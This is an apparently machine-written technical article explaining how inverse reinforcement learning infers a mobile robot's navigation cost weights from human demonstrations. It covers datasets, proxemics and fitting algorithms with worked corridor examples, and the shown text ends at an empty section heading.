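# Learning a mobile robot's objective from human demonstrations: distance to obstacles, distance to people and smooth motion

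## What it means to learn a robot's objective from people's movements

A delivery robot that meets a person in a corridor must decide how much room to leave the person, how close to drive to the wall, and how sharply to swerve or brake. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer such trade-offs from recorded human movement, so nobody has to set them by hand. An engineer picks the quantities that might matter, people supply examples of good movement, and a program searches for the weight, or importance, of each quantity that best explains the examples. The robot then uses those weights to plan its own movements. Delivery robots already drive in public, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) includes a picture of one made by Starship among the autonomous robots in use today. The book also has a section on IRL.

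### Why the shortest safe path is not enough

Suppose the corridor is 2.4 m wide. A person 0.5 m across the shoulders walks with 0.3 m between their shoulder and one wall, and a robot 0.6 m wide comes the other way down the middle. If the robot drives straight on, it passes 10 cm from the person's arm. No path is shorter, so a planner (the program that searches for a movement and sends it to the motors) will return this one if its only criteria are to arrive soon and hit nothing.

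The robots that ran in museums, railway stations and exhibitions in the 1990s and 2000s typically computed the shortest path to the next goal and followed it with a local collision-avoidance system, according to Henry, Vollmer and colleagues in *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments*, a 2010 conference paper. Kim and Pineau, who worked on a robotic wheelchair, object in *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that standard local planners treat pedestrians as mere obstacles and ignore their comfort zones. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues add in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people cooperate when they pass each other, each giving way a little, and that a robot designed only to take the fastest path does not cooperate in this way.

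An engineer could try to fix this by adding terms for comfort to the planner's criteria and adjusting them until the robot behaves well, but improving one criterion can worsen another. In the corridor above, the robot has 1 m of spare width to divide between the person's side and the wall's side, so moving it a centimetre farther from the person brings it a centimetre closer to the wall. If it moves over earlier to avoid a sharp swerve, its path gets longer. The engineer sees the effect of a setting only by running the robot, and a setting that works in this corridor may make the robot scrape along the wall of a narrower one.

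Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving to illustrate how hard it is to specify an objective by hand. A driver balances following distance, distance from the curb, distance from pedestrians, speed and a mild preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the exact weights. In practice, they report, engineers adjust the objective by hand until they get the desired behaviour, and the difficulty of doing this is a serious barrier to using planning methods that need an objective. People learning to drive are shown how to do it rather than given a list of weights. Kim and Pineau apply the same reasoning to crowds, arguing that a socially acceptable cost function is very hard to define by hand but easier to infer from a person who already moves acceptably.

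### Features, weights and the cost of a trajectory

A *demonstration* is a recorded path that a person walked or drove, used as an example of good behaviour for the robot. A *trajectory*, written ξ (xi), is a path together with its timing, which is needed to determine speed and acceleration. A line on a floor plan shows how far someone kept from the wall, but not whether they braked hard.

A *feature* is a number computed from a trajectory or a place. Path length is a feature, and so is closeness to the nearest person, or the total squared acceleration along the way, which is a common measure of how rough a movement is. An engineer usually chooses the features beforehand. Each has a *weight*, the factor by which it counts, and the weights are what the robot learns. The *cost function* is the weighted sum:

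cost(ξ) = θ·f(ξ) = θ₁f₁(ξ) + θ₂f₂(ξ) + … + θₖfₖ(ξ)

Here f(ξ) is the list of the trajectory's k feature values and θ (theta) is the list of their weights. The planner searches for the trajectory with the lowest total. Much of the literature instead uses a *reward function*, which is the same total with its sign reversed, so the planner maximises it.

If a planner always takes the lowest-cost trajectory, only the ratios between weights affect its choice, because doubling every weight doubles every cost and leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. The ratio of two weights determines how much the robot will increase one feature to reduce another. For example, if closeness has weight 2 and each metre of path has weight 1, the robot will drive up to 2 m further to lower its closeness by one unit. The size of a single weight carries little information because it depends on the feature's units.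 Length in centimetres needs a weight a hundred times smaller than length in metres.

People do not always take the cheapest path, whatever their costs may be. The same person walks the same corridor slightly differently each day. IRL therefore needs an assumption about how costs turn into behaviour, and the usual choice is the *maximum-entropy model*:

P(ξ) = exp(−θ·f(ξ)) / Z(θ), or for short P(ξ) ∝ exp(−θ·f(ξ))

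The model assumes that a person picks a trajectory with a probability that falls exponentially as its cost rises. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(−cost) over all the trajectories the person could have taken, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories of equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely. The overall size of the weights doesn't affect the planner, but here it determines how consistently the person picks low-cost trajectories. A person with large weights nearly always takes the lowest-cost one, while a person with weights near zero chooses almost at random.

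The condition that ties the weights to the recordings is *feature matching*:

Σ P(ξ) f(ξ) = f̃, where f̃ is the average of f over the demonstrations

The average feature values that the model predicts, on the left, must equal the averages in the recordings, on the right. If the people in the recordings covered 12 m on average with an average closeness of 1.3, the model's predictions must also average 12 m and 1.3.

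The exponential formula follows from combining feature matching with the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions reproduce the recorded averages, and some of them favour particular trajectories without any basis in the features. The principle, which Ziebart's group and Kretzschmar's both take from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is to choose the most spread-out of these distributions, because it adds no preference beyond the averages. Kretzschmar and colleagues derive the exponential form for continuous trajectories by maximising the entropy, a measure of spread, under the constraints that the probabilities sum to one and that each feature matches. The weights θ are the multipliers attached to the matching constraints. The algorithms described later find those weights when there are millions of possible trajectories.

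### From Ng and Russell to pedestrians

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as finding the reward function for which observed behaviour is optimal. They worked out the full set of reward functions that fit a given policy (a rule giving an action for every situation) and found that this set is always large, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits all data perfectly but is useless. To choose among the candidates, they used heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

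Four years later, Abbeel and Ng avoided this difficulty. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown true weights w*. The expert's average reward is then w* multiplied by the expert's average features. A robot with the same average features earns the same average reward, whatever w* is. If the average features differ by at most ε, the average rewards also differ by at most ε. Their algorithm looks for behaviour whose average features match the expert's, and they state that it need not recover the expert's weights.

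Many policies can share the same feature averages, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them. When demonstrators were imperfect, their method also had to mix policies to match the averages, so a robot would have to pick one at random at the start of each trip. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) solved both problems with the maximum-entropy model, which gives a single distribution over paths and assigns occasional poor choices a low probability instead of ruling them out.

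Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. When the model was given the start and end of a trip kept out of the training data, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. This is a moderate gain in predicting routes, but nobody could check the learned feature weights against what the drivers cared about. The weights could still be compared with one another once they were converted to seconds. Each road segment, for instance, carried a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds in addition to the penalties for other features.

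A year later, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, applied the method to people on foot instead of taxis. From observed walking, they learned a cost function over features of the surroundings. They used it to predict where a person would go next, so that a robot could plan paths that balance its own travel time against the disruption it causes. Because the cost depends on features rather than particular places, it still applies after a room is rearranged or in a different building. Henry and colleagues then applied the maximum-entropy model to a robot's own path through a simulated crowd, with features for crowd density, the direction of the flow of people and distance travelled. After training, the robot moved with the flow when the space was crowded and took the shortest path when it was empty. Kretzschmar and colleagues extended the approach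 to continuous trajectories with speeds and accelerations, and to several people who react to each other.

### Two paths, and why they do not fix the weights

The main reason to learn a cost function is that it can carry over to new situations. A robot that only copied recorded paths would have no path to follow in a corridor with a different layout. Abbeel and Ng make the same point about traffic, which is never the same twice. But their guarantee covers only the situations in which the features match, and a robot also has to drive in others, where the actual values of the weights begin to matter.

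In an illustrative example, a robot can take a near path or a wide path past a person. The near path has a closeness of 4, on some scale that rises as the robot gets nearer to the person. The wide path has a closeness of 1 but is 0.5 m longer. The person who drives the robot for the recordings takes the wide path 9 times in 10.

The near pass costs 4θ_closeness and the wide pass costs θ_closeness + 0.5θ_length. (The rest of the path is the same for both and cancels.) In the maximum-entropy model the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference in cost, so

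exp(3θ_closeness − 0.5θ_length) = 9, and therefore 3θ_closeness − 0.5θ_length = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

That is one equation for two unknowns. Because there are only two paths, the share of wide passes determines both the average closeness and the average length, recorded as 1.3 and 0.45 m. Any weights that produce 90% wide passes therefore match both features, so feature matching doesn't supply a second equation.

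The weights (0.90, 1), written with closeness first, satisfy the equation because 2.7 − 0.5 = 2.2. The weights (1.40, 4) also satisfy it because 4.2 − 2 = 2.2, so nobody could tell the two apart in the recorded corridor. If someone leaves a row of crates along the wall, so that the wide pass requires a detour of 2 m, the difference in cost becomes 2.7 − 2 = 0.7 under (0.90, 1) and 4.2 − 8 = −3.8 under (1.40, 4).

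| Weights (closeness, length) | Wide passes with a 0.5 m detour | Wide passes with a 2 m detour | Longest detour worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 1) | 90% | 67% | 2.7 m |
| (1.40, 4) | 90% | 2% | 1.05 m |

The last column is for a planner that always takes the path that scores better under its weights, as most robots' planners do. When the detour is 2 m, this robot always goes around the person under (0.90, 1) and always passes close to them under (1.40, 4), even though both sets of weights fit the recordings equally well.

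Even ten thousand more passes in the same corridor would only estimate the figure of 2.2 more precisely, without determining which point on the line is right. The point the robot ends up with therefore depends on the fitting program. A program that starts with both weights at zero and climbs straight towards the best fit stops at about (0.71, −0.12). The weight on length is negative there, so a longer path counts as slightly better than a shorter one. This is consistent with the data, since the driver took the longer path nine times out of ten.

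A recording with a different ratio of added length to reduced closeness does help. If the same driver, faced with the 2 m detour, goes wide two times in three, then 3θ_closeness − 2θ_length = ln 2 ≈ 0.7. Subtracting this from the earlier equation gives 1.5θ_length ≈ 1.5, so the weights are about 1 on length and 0.90 on closeness. Scaling both quantities equally doesn't help. If a 1 m detour lowers closeness by 6, both quantities are double those in the earlier encounter, and every pair of weights that satisfies the earlier equation predicts the same 99% of wide passes.

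So one kind of situation cannot fix the weights, however often people demonstrate it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch treat the general problem in much the same way, for demonstrators who randomise. They characterise all the reward functions that lead to a given behaviour in one environment, and resolve the ambiguity with demonstrations of the same reward, either in sufficiently different environments or by demonstrators who discount the future at two different rates. Only different environments are a realistic option for a corridor robot, which means recording people both where stepping aside adds almost nothing to the path's length and where it adds a lot. Even that assumes the driver was weighing closeness and length. If the driver cared about something that no feature measures, the equations still have a solution, and a later section shows how far wrong it can be.

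## Who demonstrates, and what the recordings leave out

In the corridor example, a person drove the robot to provide the demonstrations. Researchers also use filmed pedestrians, remote operators and simulated crowds. The learned weights reflect the choices of whoever controlled the recorded movements, and that person's body, goals and sense of comfort may not suit the robot or the people around it.

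### Four sources of demonstrations

The easiest way to collect a lot of data is with an overhead camera, which records the position of everyone who walks beneath it several times a second. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, gathered 43.5 hours of overhead video containing about 72,000 walks, which a tracking program traced and people then corrected. The camera doesn't record where anyone was going, but the maximum-entropy model requires each person's destination because it compares each trajectory with others that lead to the same place. Suppose someone veers left past a standing person because the shop they want is on the left. A program that takes the far end of the corridor as the destination will attribute the detour to a wish to keep away from the person.

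Recorded positions also leave out how people signal to each other. Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*, point out that walkers use gaze, head movements and posture to show where they intend to go, which most robots can't do. Two people may pass 30 cm apart because they just exchanged a glance, and a robot that copies the distance without the glance may alarm the person it passes. The two walkers also settled on that distance together, so it may not be what either of them would have preferred.

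For the MuSoHu dataset, Nguyen and colleagues had thirteen people wear a helmet with a laser scanner, cameras and microphones. The walkers covered about 100 km in 20 hours, heading to goals fixed in advance and often repeating a route in a casual, a neutral and a hurried manner. The dataset therefore includes the walker's goal and degree of hurry, which an overhead camera does not record.

When a person drives the robot, the recording contains the robot's sensor readings and usually the joystick commands. The driver of a powered wheelchair, like the one Kim and Pineau worked on, is also its passenger and feels its jolts. Someone who walks behind a delivery robot with a joystick doesn't feel the jolts and has to guess how much room passers-by want. The learned weights then reflect the driver's idea of politeness, which may differ from what makes passers-by comfortable.

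A demonstrator can operate the robot remotely. In *A Framework for Modelling Local Human-Robot Interactions based on unsupervised learning*, Ramón-Vigo, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues had an expert steer a Giraff, a telepresence robot through which an absent person can talk to people in a room. The expert drove it around one standing person in a room without obstacles, nine times on each side, while a motion-capture system recorded both positions. The researchers kept only the distance and angle between robot and person, without the timing. Their data can therefore show where this expert passes someone who stands still, but not how much weight to give speed, braking or closeness to a wall.

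In a simulated crowd, the programmer knows every position and every goal. The simulated pedestrians, however, follow a formula, often the social force model, in which each walker is attracted to a goal and repelled by neighbours. Yildirim, Suzer and Ugur (2024) write in *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation* that a model trained only on simulated walkers can at best learn the formula that already controls them. Such a model recovers the programmer's preference rather than a real pedestrian's. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of methods that learn by trial and error, concludes that real recordings lack scale and variety while synthetic ones lack realism.

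### SCAND and its successors

Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, published 138 recordings of people driving robots through public places. Four drivers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, steered a four-legged Spot at up to 1.6 m/s and a wheeled Jackal at up to 2 m/s around the University of Texas campus in Austin. The recordings total 8.7 hours and 40 km, and some include drives through the crowds outside the football stadium on game days. By comparison, Kretzschmar and colleagues had about an hour of demonstrations.

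Each recording contains joystick commands, laser scans, camera images and the robot's estimate of its own motion, but not the positions of people nearby. Anyone who wants a feature for distance to people must first detect them in the scans and images. To get recordings suitable for testing a planner, *G2-Nav* (Liao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) removed those that were too short, lacked sensor data or involved stairs, which left 83 of the 138, or 5.6 hours.

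The recordings cover some situations more than others, which matters because one kind of situation can't determine the weights. Karnan and colleagues tagged 74 cases of driving with the flow of people, but only 14 of overtaking and 6 of rounding a blind corner. All their recordings come from one American city, and they warn that the data may contain local habits such as keeping to the right.

The drivers may also have had different styles. Karnan and colleagues trained a neural network to tell two of them apart from ten seconds of driving on the same road, and it was right 74.48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that there is more than one socially acceptable way to drive. The evidence is thin, since they used sixteen trips and held out only four for validation. The network also received laser scans, so it may partly have told the drivers apart by their surroundings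 instead of their driving. If the drivers differ, a single set of weights fitted to all of them describes an average that may match none of them.

ACME is larger and more varied. Besides the overhead video, it has 29.35 hours of recordings from seven robots at eight sites in Singapore, Japan, the United States, Spain and Germany. Operators chose a goal before each trip and marked its start and end, whereas the people who recorded SCAND and MuSoHu roamed for longer. Most ACME operators also stayed as far from the robot as they safely could, so that pedestrians would think it was driving itself. SCAND's drivers walked about two metres behind their robots, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it is unclear how this affected people's reactions. ACME only partly removes this doubt, because three of its teams used suitcase robots that a person guides by hand. Recordings from these robots make up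 10.4 of the 29.35 hours. Marpally and colleagues report that at two of those sites, pedestrians responded mainly to the person holding the suitcase.

In two other collections, a program drives the robot. HuRoN, one of the datasets described and used in *Tiresias* (2026), comes from a robot that deliberately approaches pedestrians, and includes more than 4,000 encounters. *Bi3* (2026) recorded 74 participants moving in a confined laboratory space with robots under five different control programs. These collections are useful for learning how people react to a robot, but the robots' paths aren't demonstrations in the sense used here, because nobody chose them as examples of good driving.

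| Dataset | Who chose the recorded path | Size | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAND | Drivers with a joystick | 8.7 h, 40 km | Campus in Austin |
| MuSoHu | People on foot | 20 h, 100 km | Washington, DC area |
| ACME, robots | Human operators | 29.35 h | Eight sites in five countries |
| ACME, overhead video | Pedestrians | 43.5 h | Seven of those sites |
| HuRoN | A program | 75 h, 58.7 km | Five office environments |
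| *Bi3* | Programs for the robots | 10.5 h | Laboratories in the USA and France |

### The distance people want from a robot

Recordings of pedestrians show how far people stay from each other. A robot has to keep the distance that people want from a robot, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether this is smaller than the distance between people or about the same.

*A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) reports an earlier experiment with a PeopleBot robot in which 60% of participants were comfortable at the distances people usually keep from each other. The other 40% came so close that the same distance between two people would seem threatening or intimate. In *Come Closer* (2023), visitors who spoke to a robot receptionist stood between 0.41 and 1.47 m away. Most of that range is below the 1.2 to 3.6 m that proxemics, the study of personal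 distance, assigns to social encounters between people. Participants in *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020), however, approached a small robot to 48 cm on average, very close to a published figure for two people. Those who found the robot more human-like and lively stayed farther away. Familiarity also affects distance. *A proxemics game* cites a study in which the distances shrank over the first one or two sessions and then settled.

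These figures mostly describe people walking up to a robot, and someone who is happy to stand 48 cm from a robot may not want one to drive past at that distance. In *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021) note that few experiments had studied how a robot can comfortably avoid a person. They ran two, in which a humanoid and a non-humanoid robot passed people on different sides.

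People also adjust to how the robot moves. *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2016) reports that people mostly gave way to a robot that didn't react to them. The follow-up, *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*, used a robot programmed with the rule people follow when their paths cross. Whoever is going to cross first speeds up slightly, and the other slows down and steers the opposite way. Walkers then behaved much as they do with another person. An engineer therefore can't convert human–human distances into human–robot ones with a single correction factor, because the correction depends on the robot's appearance and behaviour and on how used to it people are.

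### Width, braking and turning

Tracks from overhead video usually record each person as a single point. If two walkers, each 0.5 m wide, pass with their centres 0.6 m apart, the gap between them is 10 cm. If a robot 0.6 m wide follows one of those tracks, the gap is 5 cm. Measuring distance from surface to surface corrects for the difference in width, but a walker can also turn their shoulders in a tight spot, which the robot can't do.

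Braking is harder to correct for. Suppose a walker moving at 1.4 m/s can slow down at 3 m/s², and a robot at the same speed can manage only 1 m/s² without tipping its load. The stopping distance, v²/2a, is 0.33 m for the walker and 0.98 m for the robot. A walker who passes half a metre from a doorway can stop if someone steps out, but a robot that copies both the distance and the speed can't, and would have to slow to 1 m/s. The walker may have kept half a metre because it was enough to stop in. If so, the learned weight on distance partly reflects how well people brake, and it is wrong for a robot that brakes differently.

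A walker can also step sideways, while most wheeled robots have to turn first. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that learning from walkers may require techniques that compensate for such differences and for the bobbing of a helmet-mounted sensor. Even without such techniques, a network trained on ten of their walks to map laser readings directly to speed and turning rate steered a wheeled vehicle and a four-legged robot around obstacles. The researchers offered this as a proof of concept and didn't measure how comfortable it was for people nearby.

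Driving the actual robot avoids these problems, because its limits constrain every demonstration. The recordings may still not suit a different robot. ACME's operators could make some robots speak, and they played "Attention, Robot Here" at a wider range of crowding levels with a 40 cm tall robot than with a 1.33 m tall one. Marpally and colleagues suggest this is because people notice the smaller robot less easily.

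### Danger that nobody demonstrates

Competent drivers and walkers almost never come dangerously close to anyone, so their recordings contain little information about how large the penalty for doing so should be. Suppose 60 recorded passes have a clearance of 0.6 m and none has a clearance of 0.1 m, although there were equally many ways to make each kind of pass. If the penalty for the close pass is 5 units higher, the maximum-entropy model predicts 60·exp(−5) ≈ 0.4 close passes. If it is 15 units higher, the model predicts about 0.00002. Both penalties fit the recordings, but they lead to different behaviour. A planner that adds 1 unit per metre of path will choose the close pass over a detour of more than 5 m in the first case and more than 15 m in the second. The recordings therefore give only a minimum for the penalty. How far the learned penalty exceeds that minimum depends on how steeply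 the engineer's chosen feature rises at short range.

Liao and colleagues found a related effect in SCAND. Their planner brakes when anything suddenly enters the robot's path. Switching off this emergency braking improved the match on distance, with the average gap between the planned paths and the drivers' paths falling from 0.55 m to 0.48 m, although the headings matched slightly less well. They explain that the drivers were fully aware of their surroundings and made no urgent avoidance moves.

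### Learning from failed demonstrations

One remedy is to demonstrate dangerous behaviour on purpose. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) give the program a second set of recordings, labelled as failures. The learned behaviour must still match the average features of the successes, but the program also favours behaviour that differs from the failures.

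Their reward function has two weights for each feature, one from the successes and one from the failures, and adds them together. (These are reward weights, so a negative one discourages a feature.) In each round, the program computes the maximum-entropy behaviour under the current total and updates the weights:

w_S ← w_S − α(E_S − f̃_S)

w_F = (E_F − f̃_F) / λ

f̃_S and f̃_F are the average feature values in the successful and failed recordings. E_S and E_F are the averages that the current behaviour produces from the same starting situations, and α is a step size. The first line is ordinary feature matching. The second gives a negative weight to any feature that is more common in the failures than in the current behaviour. For example, if the failed drives spend 2.1 time steps right next to a person and the current behaviour spends 0.1, then w_F is −0.5 when λ = 4 and −2 when λ = 1. The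 weights tend to oscillate, so the program can start with a large λ, which gives the failures almost no influence, and reduce it each round.

A failed drive may still do some things well, such as reaching its target. The failed drives and the learned behaviour then have similar values for that feature, so the feature's failure weight stays small.

Shiarlis and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a target and avoid a moving obstacle. The method scored higher on the true reward, which they knew, than ordinary maximum-entropy learning did. In one scenario, ordinary learning produced a reward that was flat around the obstacle, while adding failed examples produced a clear dip there. Both methods still avoided the obstacle about equally well, because the successful examples already avoided it. Adding failed examples improved avoidance when the successful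 ones showed only how to reach the target.

The test with robot data used 47 successful trajectories, in which an expert drove a telepresence robot past a standing or moving person. For safety, the researchers produced the 59 failures in a simulator by deliberately running into people, following them or standing next to them. Because the true reward for these drives was unknown, the researchers fitted one reward to the successes and another to the failures, treated both as true, and used them to generate new demonstrations. Over six runs, learning from both sets scored substantially higher on the "success" reward than learning from successes alone, and about the same on the "failure" reward. This test favours the method somewhat, because the rewards it had to recover were built from the same features it used. The researchers did not run the learned behaviour on a robot, leaving that to future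 work.

Staged failures provide evidence about close encounters that careful driving does not. But the failure weights depend on λ and on how often the driver chose to stage each kind of failure, so the people who set up the training still largely determine how many metres of detour avoiding a near miss is worth.

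## Algorithms that turn recorded paths into weights

A program has to find the weights that best explain the recorded paths. In most methods, it guesses the weights, predicts how people with those weights would move from the recorded starting points to the recorded destinations, and compares the predicted feature averages with the recorded ones. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats the process. Prediction is the hard step, and the methods differ mainly in how they do it and in what they assume about the people.

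### The loop and its gradient

Under the maximum-entropy model, the program looks for the weights that make the recordings most probable. The average log-probability of the recorded trajectories is

L(θ) = −θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

and its gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest, is

∂L/∂θ = E[f] − f̃

Here f̃ is the recorded average of the features, and E[f] is the average that the model predicts under the current weights. E[f] appears because Z(θ) sums exp(−θ·f(ξ)) over all trajectories, so differentiating −log Z(θ) gives each trajectory's features multiplied by its probability. The program takes a small step in this direction:

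θ ← θ + α(E[f] − f̃)

If the model predicts that people come closer to each other than they really did, the penalty on closeness is too small and the update raises its weight. (The update for learning from failed demonstrations had a minus sign because it used reward weights.) The updates stop when the predicted feature averages equal the recorded ones, which is the feature-matching condition. Kretzschmar and colleagues point out that finding the most spread-out distribution that matches the features is therefore the same problem as finding the most probable weights. L has no lower peaks where the loop could get stuck, but it can have a flat ridge of equally good weights.

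The corridor with a near path and a wide path illustrates the loop. With both weights at zero, the model predicts 50% wide passes, an average closeness of 2.5 and an average added length of 0.25 m. The recorded averages are 1.3 and 0.45 m. Subtracting these from the predictions gives 1.2 and −0.2, so a step with α = 0.5 changes the weights to (0.6, −0.1), and the model then predicts 86% wide passes. The next step raises this to 88%, and the loop converges to the weights given earlier, (0.71, −0.12), at which the model predicts the recorded 90%.

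With two paths, the prediction takes one line of arithmetic. But a corridor 10 m long, divided into 20 cm squares, has up to 3⁵⁰ routes, or about 7 × 10²³, if each step can go straight ahead or diagonally to either side.

### Adding up every route on a grid

Henry and colleagues avoid listing the routes by using a forward–backward pass. The backward half gives each cell a total, Z′, of exp(−cost) over all routes from that cell to the goal. The program builds these totals from neighbouring cells: it multiplies each neighbour's total by exp(−cost) of the move to it, and adds up the results. The forward half does the same from the start and gives each cell a total Z. The expected number of times that the model makes the move from cell i to cell j is then

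D_ij = Z_i · exp(−θ·f_ij) · Z′_j / Z′_start

Suppose Z_i is 0.2, the move has a cost of 1, Z′_j is 0.3, and the weights of all routes from start to goal add up to 0.11. Then D_ij = 0.2 × e⁻¹ × 0.3 / 0.11, or about 0.2, so the walker makes this move about once every five trips on average. Multiplying each D_ij by the features of its move and adding up the results gives E[f]. The amount of computation grows with the number of cells and moves instead of the number of routes.

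A crowd changes while someone walks through it, and the walker sees only part of it. Henry and colleagues therefore replay each recorded path one time step at a time. At each step, they update the crowd's density and flow in a small window around the walker, run the forward–backward pass, and compare predicted with recorded features over only the next H steps. They assume that the walker plans from what is visible, follows that plan for H steps and then plans again. The recordings contain only the path each person took, so they give no direct evidence of when a walker changed plans.

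Outside the window, the program uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates a smoothly varying quantity from scattered measurements. One process models the usual density at each place, and two more model the flow in the two directions of the floor plan. When the robot observes more people than usual, a new process estimates how far this deviation extends, and the program adds the estimated deviation to the usual density. For example, if a junction usually has 0.5 people per square metre and the robot sees 0.9, the extra 0.4 fades with distance from the observation. The program handles the new measurements separately because they are much more informative about the current crowd than the old ones and would have too little influence if combined with them.

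The learned weights depend on how far walkers are assumed to see. Suppose a walker notices a jam 15 m ahead and turns off early, but the program only considers what is within 5 m. The recorded path is then longer than predicted, with no visible reason for the detour, so the loop lowers the weight on length. Random mistakes distort the weights less, because the maximum-entropy model gives some probability to imperfect paths.

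Henry and colleagues' demonstrations violated the assumption, because their simulator moved each pedestrian using information about the entire crowd. The learned paths were still about a third closer to the simulated pedestrians' paths than the shortest paths were, on average over six runs.

### Following the best continuation

Kim and Pineau also use a grid, but their model predicts one move at a time:

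P(a | s) = exp(−Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(−Q*(s, a′))

Q*(s, a) is the total cost of making move a from cell s and then following the lowest-cost path. The sum covers all the moves available from s. The driver may choose a poor move, but the model evaluates each move as if all later moves will be optimal.

Kim and Pineau's model can give different predictions from the maximum-entropy model. If a move to the left leads to one route of cost 3 and a move to the right leads to ten such routes, the maximum-entropy model predicts that the driver goes right ten times in eleven, because all eleven routes are equally likely. Kim and Pineau's model predicts an even split, because the best continuation has the same cost on both sides. The two methods can therefore infer different weights from the same driving through an open hall.

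One Bayesian method combines the probability of the recordings with a prior, which expresses how plausible each set of weights was beforehand, and returns the most probable set. In practice, the prior is an L1 penalty, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which the program subtracts from the log-probability of the recordings. This has the same effect as believing beforehand that most weights are close to zero. A feature gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds.

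All three weights for the crowd's speed came out at zero. Kim and Pineau suggest that this information is of no use because people in a crowd walk at such similar speeds. Their wheelchair also drove at a constant speed, so the driver couldn't slow down in response to fast walkers. A zero weight may therefore mean that the driver had no chance to show a preference during the recordings.

The penalty and the update rule also affect which set of weights the program chooses when many fit equally well, as in the corridor with two paths. Henry and colleagues multiply each weight by exp(γ(E[f] − f̃)), where γ is the step size, instead of adding to it. A weight that starts positive then stays positive, so a longer path can never count as an advantage, but the result depends on the starting guess.

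| How the program fits the weights | Final weights (closeness, length) | Longest detour worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, from (0, 0) | (0.71, −0.12) | No limit |
| Multiplying, from (1, 1) | (0.90, 1.02) | 2.7 m |
| Multiplying, from (1, 4) | (1.37, 3.80) | 1.1 m |
| Very small L1 penalty | (0.73, 0) | No limit |

All four results predict that 90% of passes will be wide. The L1 penalty sets the weight on path length to zero, because closeness alone can explain the recordings. A robot with the L1 weights would therefore take a detour of any length to avoid a close pass.

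### Trajectories without a grid

A grid becomes unwieldy when speed and acceleration matter. If the 10 m corridor is 2.4 m wide, it has 600 squares. Eight headings, ten speeds and ten accelerations per square give 480,000 possible states for one person and about 10¹⁷ for three people together.

Kretzschmar and colleagues instead describe each trajectory as a spline, a chain of smooth curves that join at control points. Each control point has a position and a velocity, so a 10-second trajectory with one point per second takes 44 numbers. The program can calculate the acceleration at any moment directly from these numbers.

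No program can add up all the possible splines, so Kretzschmar and colleagues estimate E[f] from a random sample. They use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the list of numbers as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is the cost. The program gives the ball a random push, follows it for several steps, and then accepts or rejects its end point. The acceptance rule makes trajectories appear in the sample in proportion to their probability under the model. The slope of the landscape guides the ball, so the program spends little time on implausible trajectories. The method needs features that change smoothly with the trajectory.

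Using only the lowest-cost trajectory's features as E[f] is quicker but biases the weights. Suppose real walkers wobble, and their squared acceleration averages 2.0, while the lowest-cost trajectory has 0.5. The predicted value is too low, so the loop lowers the weight on acceleration, as if people didn't mind jerky movement. Kretzschmar and colleagues report that an earlier method from their group, which used this shortcut, underestimated feature values and favoured very unlikely ways of passing. Ten people who watched animations of walkers judged 68% of the sampling method's trajectories to be human, compared with 40% of the earlier method's and 79% of the real human ones.

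Sampling is too slow to repeat while the robot drives, so the robot follows the most likely trajectory instead. It therefore moves more smoothly and consistently than the people it learned from, and its feature averages may not match theirs. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on matching averages, so it doesn't apply here.

Pérez-Higueras (2018), in *Social navigation of autonomous robots in populated environments*, uses the robot's own planner, RRT*, inside the learning loop. RRT* grows a tree of paths from the robot's position. It adds random points, connects each one to the tree at the lowest possible cost, and reroutes nearby branches through the new point if that lowers their cost. With unlimited time, it approaches the lowest-cost path. Pérez-Higueras stops it after a fixed time, so repeated runs return slightly different paths, and he uses the average of their features as E[f].

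An advantage is that the learned weights account for the imperfect paths returned by the planner that will use them. However, those paths vary because computing time is limited, which is not why human paths vary. A faster computer would bring the planner's paths closer to the optimum and could therefore change the learned weights. The method also assumes that demonstrators move much as the planner does. The test of the algorithm could not check this, because Pérez-Higueras used RRT* itself to produce the demonstrations, in 30 household scenes with known weights and the same features. He reports that the method recovered the demonstrated behaviour, which shows that the loop can find weights when the demonstrator is an RRT* planner.

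### Passing on the left or the right

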